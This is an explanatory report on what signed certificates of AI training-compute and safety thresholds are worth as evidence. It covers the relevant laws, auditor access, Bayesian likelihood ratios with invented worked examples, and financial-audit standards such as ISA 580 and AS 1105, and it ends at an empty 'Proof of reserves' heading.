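# Certificates that an AI compute or safety threshold was met: what they are worth as evidence

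## What do these certificates say, and who signs them?

In artificial intelligence, a threshold certificate is a signed statement that a training run or a finished model did or did not reach a stated level of computation or safety. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the simple arithmetic steps used to train a model, and several laws attach duties to models whose training took more than a set number of them. A safety threshold might be, for example, a degree of skill at weapons design that a model must not have, or a strength of safeguard that must be in place before release. Companies that develop models sign these certificates, as do their officers and the outside auditors and evaluators they hire.

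Regulators, investors and the public rely on these certificates because they cannot check for themselves whether the threshold was met. To do so, they would need job logs, accounts of chip-hours, run configurations, raw test outputs and records of decisions. Companies keep most of this material private, partly for sound reasons of security and trade secrecy. Often the certifier, meaning whoever signs, has not seen these records either. A certifier who read the logs and one who read only a memo about them can sign identically worded certificates.

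### From the machine to the signature

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for some months, using 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. The company states that the model stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

Counters on the chips automatically record how hard each chip worked, and the scheduling software logs which job ran on which chips, when, and under whose account. Neither record contains the model's total FLOP, which is the figure needed to decide whether the legal threshold was met. Someone has to estimate FLOP from chip activity, using one of several methods, and decide which jobs belonged to the model, since the logs give each job's label but not its purpose. Anyone using the logs also has to trust that none are missing. If the company rented some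 of its chips, another firm may hold part of the record.

An engineer at the invented company then writes an internal summary that mistakenly counts only the main run. California's frontier AI law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. The right total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold. The engineer added up the wrong set of jobs, though nobody falsified a log entry, and readers of the summary can't see which jobs were included because it gives only a single number. Honest engineers could also reach different totals, since the definition does not mention abandoned attempts or the computation another model uses to produce training data.

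Next, an officer signs. The officer has the authority to request the logs but probably not the days needed to work through them, so they rely on the summary. The signed statement tends to omit any margin of error, so "about 8 × 10^25, give or take a fifth" becomes "below 10^26".

An outside auditor's value depends on which records the auditor can see. One who can choose logs and inspect them may notice the reinforcement learning jobs and ask which model they served. If the auditor receives only the summary and the officer's letter, the company's figure is a representation, a statement of fact that the certifier has not checked. The auditor can still sign in good conscience, because the summary correctly puts 8 × 10^25 below 10^26.

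The reader of the certificate has the least access to the logs and may not see the auditor's full report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, a developer publishes a high-level summary of its audit and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that the state might receive some. The developer must keep the full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

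A safety test leaves a similar trail, from raw transcripts of the model's answers to a score, then to a judgement of whether the model is dangerous, and finally to a paragraph in a published document. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, says that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test and seldom lets an outsider tell whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding.

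### Three claims that share a phrase

"Threshold met" can mean that a training run crossed a compute level at which duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, current to 27 July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, and must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets it. The deadline is this early because companies allocate computing resources before training starts and so can know in advance whether a run will cross the threshold, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A company gains little by making this claim falsely, since it brings obligations. A company is more likely to leave a model unreported, and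 the Commission may then designate the model itself if it becomes aware of it.

Meeting a threshold can also mean that a training run stayed under a limit. Companies then have the opposite incentive, because making the claim lets them avoid duties or keep a promise. Yet neither the EU's notification rule nor the laws of California, New York and Illinois require anyone to sign such a claim. A developer below the limit files nothing, so outsiders have to infer the claim from the missing filing. Signed statements would matter most under a cap on training, which none of these laws imposes.

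The phrase can also mean that a model passed a safety test. In the three American states, the developer sets the relevant thresholds itself, in a document the laws call a frontier AI framework, and then reports on its own assessments. "Met" can be bad news, as when a model meets the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, or good news, as when its safeguards meet the required standard. A certificate therefore has to name the threshold and say whether meeting it indicates danger or safety. It also needs a date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it.

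These certificates also differ in scope. "The run that produced this model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP" is a claim about one run, and the records of that run would mostly settle it. "We trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP" is a claim about everything the company did, and records from known runs cannot settle it, because a run could be missing from the list. Auditors call this the question of completeness. Safety claims differ in scope too. A test result for one model does not cover an unreleased model that the company's own staff already use. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion drawn by treating a part, such as a single model or component, as enough to assess the whole. They want auditors to examine the company, including its hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

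### Who signs, and what they can see

Developers sign these certificates more often than anyone else. A developer holds nearly all the records, but the employees who draft the statement see only what their colleagues pass to them, and both groups work for a business that wants to release its product.

When an officer signs in person, outsiders have a name to hold responsible. Current AI law makes little use of this. None of the three state laws requires a particular officer to certify a compute figure or a test result; the duties fall on the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers proceedings that may end in a fine, comes a little closer. When a provider answers the Commission's preliminary findings, it must attach written proof that the people who submit the answer may act for the company. This proof doesn't show whether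 they have looked at the facts.

Outside certifiers differ most in what information they see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does give assessors non-public access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit supports, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level.

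A public authority can be in a stronger position than a hired auditor. The EU's AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the information a provider has supplied is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, lists what the Commission may demand: source code, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access up to the level that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. These powers are better suited to checking what a model can do than how much computation its training used, although employee-level access might well extend to the training logs. The Commission is not obliged to use these powers in either case.

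### What the law requires

The table covers four laws. Its New York entry follows the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The state laws define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Who must state what | Must anyone inspect records? | Penalty for a false statement |
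|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP (European Commission text) | The provider notifies the Commission that a model meets the threshold, with supporting information | No; the Commission may demand access | Fines under Article 101 of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53, 10^26 FLOP (AGORA copy) | A large developer publishes its safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
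| New York RAISE Act, 10^26 FLOP, from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate print) | As in California, plus a filing on ownership and contacts | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for false information in the ownership filing |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, 10^26 FLOP, audits from 1 January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly text) | As in New York, plus a yearly report on compliance that an outside lead auditor signs | The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" | For the developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million, with the same daily penalty for the ownership filing; the Act sets none for the auditor |

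The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's revenue. The original version of New York's law allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the amended limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The wording of the prohibitions matters more than the size of the penalties. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. They also forbid large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. All three exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An officer who relied on a plausible summary from competent staff could well fall within that exemption, so a certificate can be wrong without anyone having broken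 the rule on false statements. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the clauses that set the million-dollar penalties name only large ones.

These prohibitions may not cover a false compute figure, since a number of operations is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. Under the text of the laws, a large company that understated its compute would more clearly face a penalty for the reports it then failed to publish, but the state would have to discover the true figure before it could impose that penalty. California's legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that "are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

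Of the four jurisdictions, only Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which may help readers tell whether the auditor inspected logs or read summaries. But the Act grants the auditor access without listing any records the auditor must examine. The auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, so the Act does not expressly require a fresh compute count or a repeat of any safety test. The duty to hire an auditor also applies only to companies that already count as large frontier developers, so a company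 that says all its models are below 10^26 FLOP does not have to show an auditor the basis for that claim.

California instead regulates the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register, keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and decline work where a financial or other interest would impair their objectivity. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. Neither law requires developers to get an audit. An executive order of 18 September brings some deadlines forward by about a year and raises the possibility of placing state-recognised verifiers inside frontier companies.

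### The White House accord

At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

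Trump called the accord morally binding, but a National Law Review commentary notes that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties, and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must be shown, what methods the auditor should use, or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm that interviews managers and reads policies, or one that pulls job logs and reruns tests, and the public might see the same announcement either way.

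The signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, later met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. According to the White House, as reported by Reuters, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards that the auditor is to check.

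## How far should a certificate change a reader's mind?

To judge how much to believe a certificate, a reader needs at least a rough idea of how likely its signer was to approve a false claim. An auditor who checks job logs is less likely to certify a wrong compute figure than one who only interviews managers.

Probability theory supplies the rule. The reader starts with prior odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a chance of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. On getting new evidence, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio: the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. This is Bayes' rule:

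posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. By the time a certificate appears, the developer has usually made the same claim itself, so the reader has to judge the certificate as an addition to the developer's word. The ratio that matters is then:

P(certificate | developer's statement, claim true) ÷ P(certificate | developer's statement, claim false)

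The vertical bar means "given". Among all developers who say they stayed under the limit, we are comparing how often the auditor signs for those who did with how often it signs for those who didn't.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a reader starts with an 80% chance that a developer's run stayed under the limit. Developers of this kind say "under the limit" 99% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false. The statement therefore multiplies the reader's odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.50, or 1.98, raising them from 4 to 1 to 7.92 to 1, a chance of about 89%.

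An auditor who has no access to the logs and signs whatever the developer says is equally likely to sign a true claim or a false one. The certificate's ratio is then 1, and the chance that the claim is true stays at 89%. An auditor who spot-checks the logs signs 98% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.40, or 2.45, and the chance rises to about 95%. A thorough auditor, who signs 98% of true claims but only 5% of false ones, has a ratio of 19.6 and raises the chance to about 99.4%.

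The same auditors have different effects on readers who start out more suspicious:

| Evidence | Reader starts at 80% | Reader starts at 50% | Reader starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement alone | 89% | 66% | 33% |
| Statement and auditor without access | 89% | 66% | 33% |
| Statement and spot-checking auditor | 95% | 83% | 55% |
| Statement and thorough auditor | 99.4% | 97% | 91% |

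Even if the thorough auditor passes only 5% of false claims, far fewer than 95% of the claims that auditor passes may be true. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, call the mistake of assuming otherwise the false positive fallacy. Their example is a laboratory that wrongly reports a DNA match in 1 of every 100 comparisons between samples that don't match. If police found the suspect by testing many people, and the odds before the test that the suspect was the source were 1 to 1,000, a reported match is genuine less than one time in ten.

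Readers seldom have percentages like these, and some people object to assigning them at all. The philosopher Mario Bunge holds that probability measures the likelihood of random events and has no bearing on whether a witness is truthful. David Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, replies that this treats one view of probability as the only one. Schum spent decades working out likelihood ratios for different kinds of testimony, but concedes that Bayes' rule needs at least one starting probability that rests on judgement, and that no single theory accounts for everything people mean by the weight of evidence. It would be silly to report that a real certificate had raised the odds by a factor of 2.45. But an auditor who signs whether or not the threshold was met has a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever numbers go in the other rows.

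### When a second voice adds nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved a more general form of this last point. He asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the experts on each side. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing from hearing them too.

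The proof takes two lines. The likelihood ratio for two people, X and Y, who both believe a claim is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, claim true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it, claim false)

If an auditor is just as likely to certify a developer's claim when it is false as when it is true, the certificate adds no evidence beyond the developer's own claim. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This is true even of an auditor who turns away a fifth of clients because of a full schedule and signs for all the rest, and so agrees with the developer only 80% of the time.

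Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence to the first. The second person may reach the belief independently, as another eyewitness does, or may start from the first person's reasons and look for objections that the first person never considered. An auditor who pulls job logs checks the claim independently. An auditor who gets only the developer's summary, but asks which model the reinforcement learning jobs served, works from the developer's reasons and might still catch the mistake.

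David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The cancellation does follow if the two probabilities are equal, but for certificates they may sometimes differ, even when the auditor never opens a log. An auditor who accepts only clients with a long record of accurate statements will sign more true claims than false ones. A reader therefore learns something from the auditor's decision to accept a client, but very little if they already know the client's record.

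A second auditor's agreement adds little if that auditor is likely to repeat the first one's errors. In the invented example, the spot-checking auditor brought the reader's confidence to 95%. If a second auditor with the same success rates checks different logs, errs independently and agrees, that rises to about 98%. If the second auditor reads the same files and misses the same things, it stays at 95%. In DNA testing, a 1996 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that the best safeguard against error was to allow re-testing. Two independent tests that each go wrong 1 time in 100 will both go wrong only 1 time in 10,000. But an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993, despite eleven alibi witnesses, partly because a laboratory had misread a mixture of two people's DNA as one person's, and Thompson and colleagues point out that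 a second test can repeat this kind of error.

People are bad at discounting repetition. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, gave 20 people written evidence from invented criminal cases. In four instances, two about equally credible witnesses reported the same event. When the participants judged each piece of testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first. The slopes relating the two weights ran from 0.84 to 1.16, where 1 means equal weight. Schum and Martin also had them judge the small steps separately, such as how likely the witness was to report the event if it hadn't happened, and combined the answers by formula. The slopes then fell to between 0.17 and 0.66. This was a small study of mock trials, but readers of certificates can use the same remedy. A reader with three signatures can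 ask, for each one, how that signer would have found out if the claim was false.

### The ceiling that false signatures set

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the chance that the auditor signs a true claim. This is at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that the auditor signs a false claim. The ratio is at most 2.5 for an auditor who signs 40% of false claims, and at most 20 for one who signs 5%.

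DNA evidence shows how much damage a small error rate can do. A laboratory may report a match between samples from different people because the two happen to share a profile, or because somebody swapped a tube or misread a result. If the laboratory always reports a genuine match, Thompson and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio is

1 ÷ [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

where RMP is the chance of a coincidental match and FPP is the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ. Take a coincidence rate of one in a billion and prior odds of 1 to 1,000. With a perfect laboratory, the posterior odds are a million to one that the suspect is the source. If the laboratory errs 1 time in 10,000, they drop to 10 to 1, and at 1 in 1,000 they are even. When Thompson and colleagues wrote, many courts refused to admit a DNA match without a sound figure for coincidence, yet no court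 had turned one away for want of a figure for laboratory error.

It is also easy to be precise about the wrong thing with compute certificates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor would miss 1 in 1,000 false claims because it misestimated FLOP from chip activity, and 1 in 10 because jobs were missing from the list. A certificate could then multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by at most about 9.9. Counting FLOP perfectly would raise that limit only to 10, while halving the chance of missing jobs would raise it to nearly 20.

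A reader's doubt about what the auditor did has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the signer was the thorough auditor and a 10% chance that it was the one who signs anything. The certificate's ratio is then about 6.8, compared with 19.6 if the signer were certainly the thorough auditor. If the chances are fifty-fifty, the ratio is only 1.9. It falls this fast because the auditor who signs anything accounts for most of the chance that a false claim is signed. An audit report that lists which logs the auditor chose and opened can therefore help the reader more than a modest improvement in the audit.

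### How weight drains away along a chain

Goldman imagines a driver who sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Some philosophers hold that a bare assertion always gives a listener some reason to accept it, but even on that view, seeing the blindfold defeats the reason.

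Schum gives a fuller list of what can go wrong with a witness. A competent witness had access to the event and understood it well enough to report it properly. Schum treats credibility separately and divides it into veracity (whether the witness believes what they are reporting), objectivity (whether the belief came from the evidence or from what the witness expected or wanted) and observational sensitivity (how good the witness's senses and the conditions were). To test this division against legal practice, he used more than fifty treatises to collect 24 questions that lawyers ask to attack or support a witness, and he found that each bore on at least one of the three attributes.

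The people behind a compute certificate can fail in different ways. The engineer who left out the reinforcement learning run had full access and was sincere, but misunderstood which jobs the law counts. The officer who relied on that engineer's summary was also sincere, but had no access. An auditor may have seen every log and still have read the doubtful ones generously, for fear of losing the client. Schum complains of intelligence reports that tell readers to believe a source because the source had good access, and calls this "an open invitation to inferential miscarriage". Direct access makes it possible for an auditor to notice a false claim, but whether the auditor does notice, and then refuses to sign, depends on the rest of the list.

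Interest can also add weight to a statement. Schum and Martin's formulas confirm the common view that testimony against a witness's own preference deserves more credit than the same testimony from someone with no stake in the matter. Suppose the developer in the example admits to having gone over the limit whenever it does not say "under the limit". If it admits this 50% of the time when the run did go over and 1% of the time when it didn't, the admission favours "over" by 50 to 1. It lowers the reader's probability that the run was under the limit from 80% to about 7%, whereas the developer's denial raised that probability by only nine points.

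When one person reports what another has said, every attribute of each speaker's credibility matters. Schum borrows an image from the historian Marc Bloch, who compared a historian relying on hearsay to someone at the back of a column of troops, who gets news from the front only after it has passed through all the ranks. Each retelling can weaken the evidence. Suppose the logs are right, and an engineer, an officer and an auditor pass the result along in turn, each relying only on the person before. Each passes on "under" correctly 98% of the time and turns "over" into "under" 10% of the time. The engineer's report of "under" is then 9.8 times as likely if the total was under the threshold as if it was over. That ratio falls to 5.1 after the officer restates the result, and to 3.6 for the auditor's certificate, which is all the reader sees.

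If any one of the three is careless and turns "over" into "under" half the time, the final ratio is about 1.6. Schum and Martin prove more generally that, as long as each step depends only on the one before, a chain is never stronger than its weakest link, and the position of that link makes no difference. So if the engineer at the start of the chain is careless, a company gains little by hiring a distinguished auditor for the end, unless the auditor checks the logs.

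### Can a certifier pass on knowledge it lacks?

An example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey could help defend the auditor who never looked. A schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but, out of duty, teaches it accurately from good books. Her pupils seem to come away knowing that humans evolved, although she does not know it herself, because knowing something requires believing it. If a teacher can pass on knowledge that she lacks, perhaps an auditor can too.

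One traditional answer is that somebody further back in the chain did know. The philosopher Joachim Horvath states the intuition more carefully, as the claim that at least the first speaker in a chain of testimony must have access to some source other than testimony. He argues that even this weaker claim has exceptions. But in the ordinary case, the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists behind the textbook, and the knowledge of a certificate's readers would come from the engineer who read the logs.

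Lackey's example does show that a reader can learn something true from an auditor who has seen nothing. A reader who never heard the developer's own statement, and sees only a certificate that repeats it, should give that certificate the developer's ratio of 1.98 and raise their confidence from 80% to 89%. If the reader later hears the statement from the developer, their confidence should stay at 89%, because they have already counted that evidence.

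Lackey has also argued that experts have a special duty to check the evidence themselves. *Knowledge and Assertion*, a critique of her view, describes another of her cases, in which an oncologist named Matilda gives a patient a cancer diagnosis on a colleague's word, without details of the tests. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey holds that she is still in no position to assert it, because an expert's responsibilities may include "having reviewed the test results firsthand" and being able to explain the conclusion. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (2024) raises the strong objection that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable, and common, for experts to assert things they know only from others.

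That objection also holds for audits. A lead auditor who signs for a large company has to rely on specialists who understand chip counters or scheduling software. But a specialist on the auditor's own team who opens the logs may catch a false claim that the developer's staff missed or hid. Relying on the developer's staff adds no new check. Lackey's point about duty matters for a different reason, which is that readers expect experts to have looked at the evidence themselves. A reader who mistakes the auditor without access for the thorough one will be 99.4% confident in the claim when the evidence supports 89%. That reader will expect about one certificate in 160 to be false, when about one in nine will be.

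### Silence, refusals and a bare "pass"

An auditor's refusal to sign gives readers information. In the worked example, the thorough auditor refuses 2% of true claims and 95% of false ones. If readers learn of a refusal, the chance that the run was under the limit drops from 89% to about 14%. Clients of the auditor who signs everything don't run this risk, and their certificates give readers no evidence that a run was under the limit.

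Readers may never hear of a refusal, however. Suppose a developer can approach up to three spot-checking auditors, one after another, and publish the first certificate it gets. If the auditors err independently, 78% of false claims will be certified by at least one of them, against nearly 100% of true ones. The published certificate's likelihood ratio falls from 2.45 to about 1.3, even though each auditor is as careful as before. The reader should then be 91% confident in the claim, down from 95% if the developer could approach only one auditor. To judge the certificate, the reader needs to know how many auditors the developer asked.

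Schum lists several reasons why expected evidence might be missing: someone lost or destroyed it, it never existed, the searcher looked in the wrong place, or someone is holding it back. Only the last suggests that the evidence would hurt the person who has it. Schum and Martin show that a failure to produce evidence can be as informative as testimony on the point. Its weight depends on how often developers under the limit would refuse to produce the evidence, compared with those over it. If 30% of developers under the limit refuse to open their logs, for reasons of secrecy, and 90% of those over it refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of one third. It would lower a reader's confidence that the developer is under the limit from 89% to about 73%.

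Where developers below the threshold have no legal duty to file, a missing filing can be weak evidence that a developer is below it. If every developer under the threshold files nothing, and half of those over it also file nothing, a missing filing has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "under". That is almost the same as the ratio for the developer's own statement in the worked example.

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows that, under some conditions, buyers can infer a product's quality from the seller's silence. In the model, a seller can prove the quality or withhold the information, but cannot lie. Suppose AI developers face the same choice about their compute figures, and a lower figure is better. If every developer kept quiet, readers would assume an average figure for all of them, so a developer with a low figure would gain by publishing it. The average among the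 silent developers would then be higher, so those with the next lowest figures would publish too, and so on until only those with the highest figures had any reason to stay silent. Readers should therefore assume that a developer who publishes nothing has a figure among the highest.

The unravelling argument, that silence implies a bad figure, holds only if proof takes little effort or risk and readers know the developer has the figure. With frontier models, publication may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, so a developer well under the limit can have a legitimate reason not to publish. The argument is stronger when a developer could disclose a number with little effort or risk and chooses not to.

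A certificate that reads only "below 10^26 FLOP" withholds information in this way, because it omits the auditor's estimate and its error. Suppose the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of a tenth of the estimate. Leaving aside what the reader believed beforehand, the chance that the true figure is over the limit is 0.6% if the estimate is 8 × 10^25 and 30% if it is 9.5 × 10^25. Both estimates support the same certificate. Milgrom's sceptical reader would assume that the estimate was close to the limit. A developer with a comfortable margin could correct that impression by publishing the estimate and its error.

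The certifier may not want to publish more. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a single certifier who learns the quality of a seller's product, sets a fee and decides in advance what to disclose. The certifier can earn the most by revealing very little, in some versions only that the product meets a minimum standard. Sellers still pay because buyers assume the worst about an uncertified product. The certifier in the model is always honest and accurate, so neither dishonesty nor lack of access explains the result. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure in the model, but in practice it also gives a developer more auditors to try if one refuses a certificate.

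## What may an auditor sign on the company's word?

Near the end of a financial audit, the chief executive and chief financial officer usually sign a letter to the auditor. In it they state, among other things, that they have handed over all the financial records and that no material transaction is missing from the books. Auditors call these statements written representations. An auditor must obtain the letter but may not base an opinion on it alone.

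Standards for auditing frontier AI are only beginning to appear, so the rules for financial audits are a useful guide to what a certifier may accept on a company's word. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies.

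### The letter from management

ISA 580 is the international rule on these letters. The British regulator's edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), says that representations are necessary evidence but "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". Even a reliable letter doesn't reduce the other evidence an auditor has to gather. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), keeps the same rule. The American version, from the PCAOB, describes representations as part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for audit procedures.

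Auditors ask for the letter anyway because they can't learn everything they need from records. An auditor can inspect every file the company supplies and still not know whether any are missing. Records also don't always show what managers intend. Both problems arise with compute. The logs in the invented example gave each job's label but not its purpose, so an auditor may have to ask whether a run was an abandoned experiment or part of the model's training. ISA 580 allows a representation to support other evidence on such a point, and auditors can also consider whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past.

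The sample letter in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* has signature lines for the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who confirm its contents "to the best of our knowledge and belief". An AI developer's version might read, "We have given you the job records for every cluster we own or rent, and no training run is missing." The officer in the invented example could sign that in good faith even though the company's total was 3 × 10^25 FLOP too low, because the records did include the jobs that the engineer left out of the total. Under ISA 580, the auditor may ask managers to confirm that they made suitable inquiries, for instance of staff engineers, before signing. That would have helped only if the officer had asked which stages of training the engineer counted.

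If the letter conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate, and may have to reconsider how far to trust management on everything else. An auditor who seriously doubts management's integrity, or whose client won't sign the core statements, must decline to give any opinion (a "disclaimer"). The American rule is similar. The PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* explains that management's refusal to provide a written representation is enough to rule out an unqualified opinion, meaning one without exceptions.

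A signed letter adds little to a reader's confidence, because nearly all managers will sign it, whether or not they are honest. A missing signature is much more informative. The letter also helps to show later who vouched for what, and managers may check more carefully if they know they will have to sign.

Auditors don't always do the further work. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, reports that PCAOB inspectors found some auditors had responded to a risk of fraud only by making inquiries.

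### Which evidence counts for more

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence mainly by its source. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. Information the company produces is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. The international standard, ISA 500, ranks evidence similarly and also places documents above spoken answers.

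An officer's answer in an interview is among the weakest evidence that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Under AS 1105, asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. A written summary is only a little better, and three summaries drawn from the same engineer's spreadsheet would not help much, because more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality.

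Job logs that the auditor extracts from the scheduling software are better evidence, but the company still produced them, so the auditor must test either the logs themselves or the controls meant to keep them accurate and complete. A usage statement that a cloud provider sends straight to the auditor comes from outside the company. If the company forwards the same statement as an electronic file, the auditor must find out how the company received and stored it, and either check whether the company altered it or test the controls that would prevent this.

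The auditor also has to choose a test that can detect the right kind of error. AS 1105 distinguishes tests for overstatement from tests for understatement. An auditor who recalculates the FLOP for each job on the developer's list can find arithmetic mistakes in either direction, but not a run missing from the list. To look for missing runs, the auditor has to start from another source, perhaps chip invoices, and check whether the list accounts for all the capacity of those chips.

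How an auditor picks items also matters. If a developer's list has 1,000 jobs and the engineer left three reinforcement learning jobs on it out of the total, a random sample of 50 has only about a 14% chance of including any of the three. An auditor who examines the 50 largest jobs will find all three if they are in that group, but AS 1105 doesn't allow the auditor to project those results onto the other 950. A random sample does support a conclusion about the whole list, though neither method reveals a job that isn't on it.

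In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its international standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, partly to keep up with new technology. Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) are due by 15 December.

### How strong a conclusion the auditor gives

After gathering evidence, an auditor must still decide how strong a conclusion it supports. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, could cover a compute figure. It offers two levels of assurance.

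To give reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the run used less than 10^26 FLOP." Financial audits aim for this level, which the PCAOB describes as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance".

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The work may be mostly inquiries and checks that figures look plausible when compared with each other. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP." Its value as evidence depends on how likely the auditor's work was to reveal a run over the limit. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarise the work. It also requires an auditor who finds signs of a material error to do more work before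 concluding.

A company can also hire an accountant for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which they agree on a list of steps and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving a conclusion. The accountant might write, "We compared the total in the company's summary with the total in its spreadsheet and found that they agree." That could be true even if the spreadsheet leaves out a quarter of the computation. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the steps were the right ones.

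### Proof of reserves

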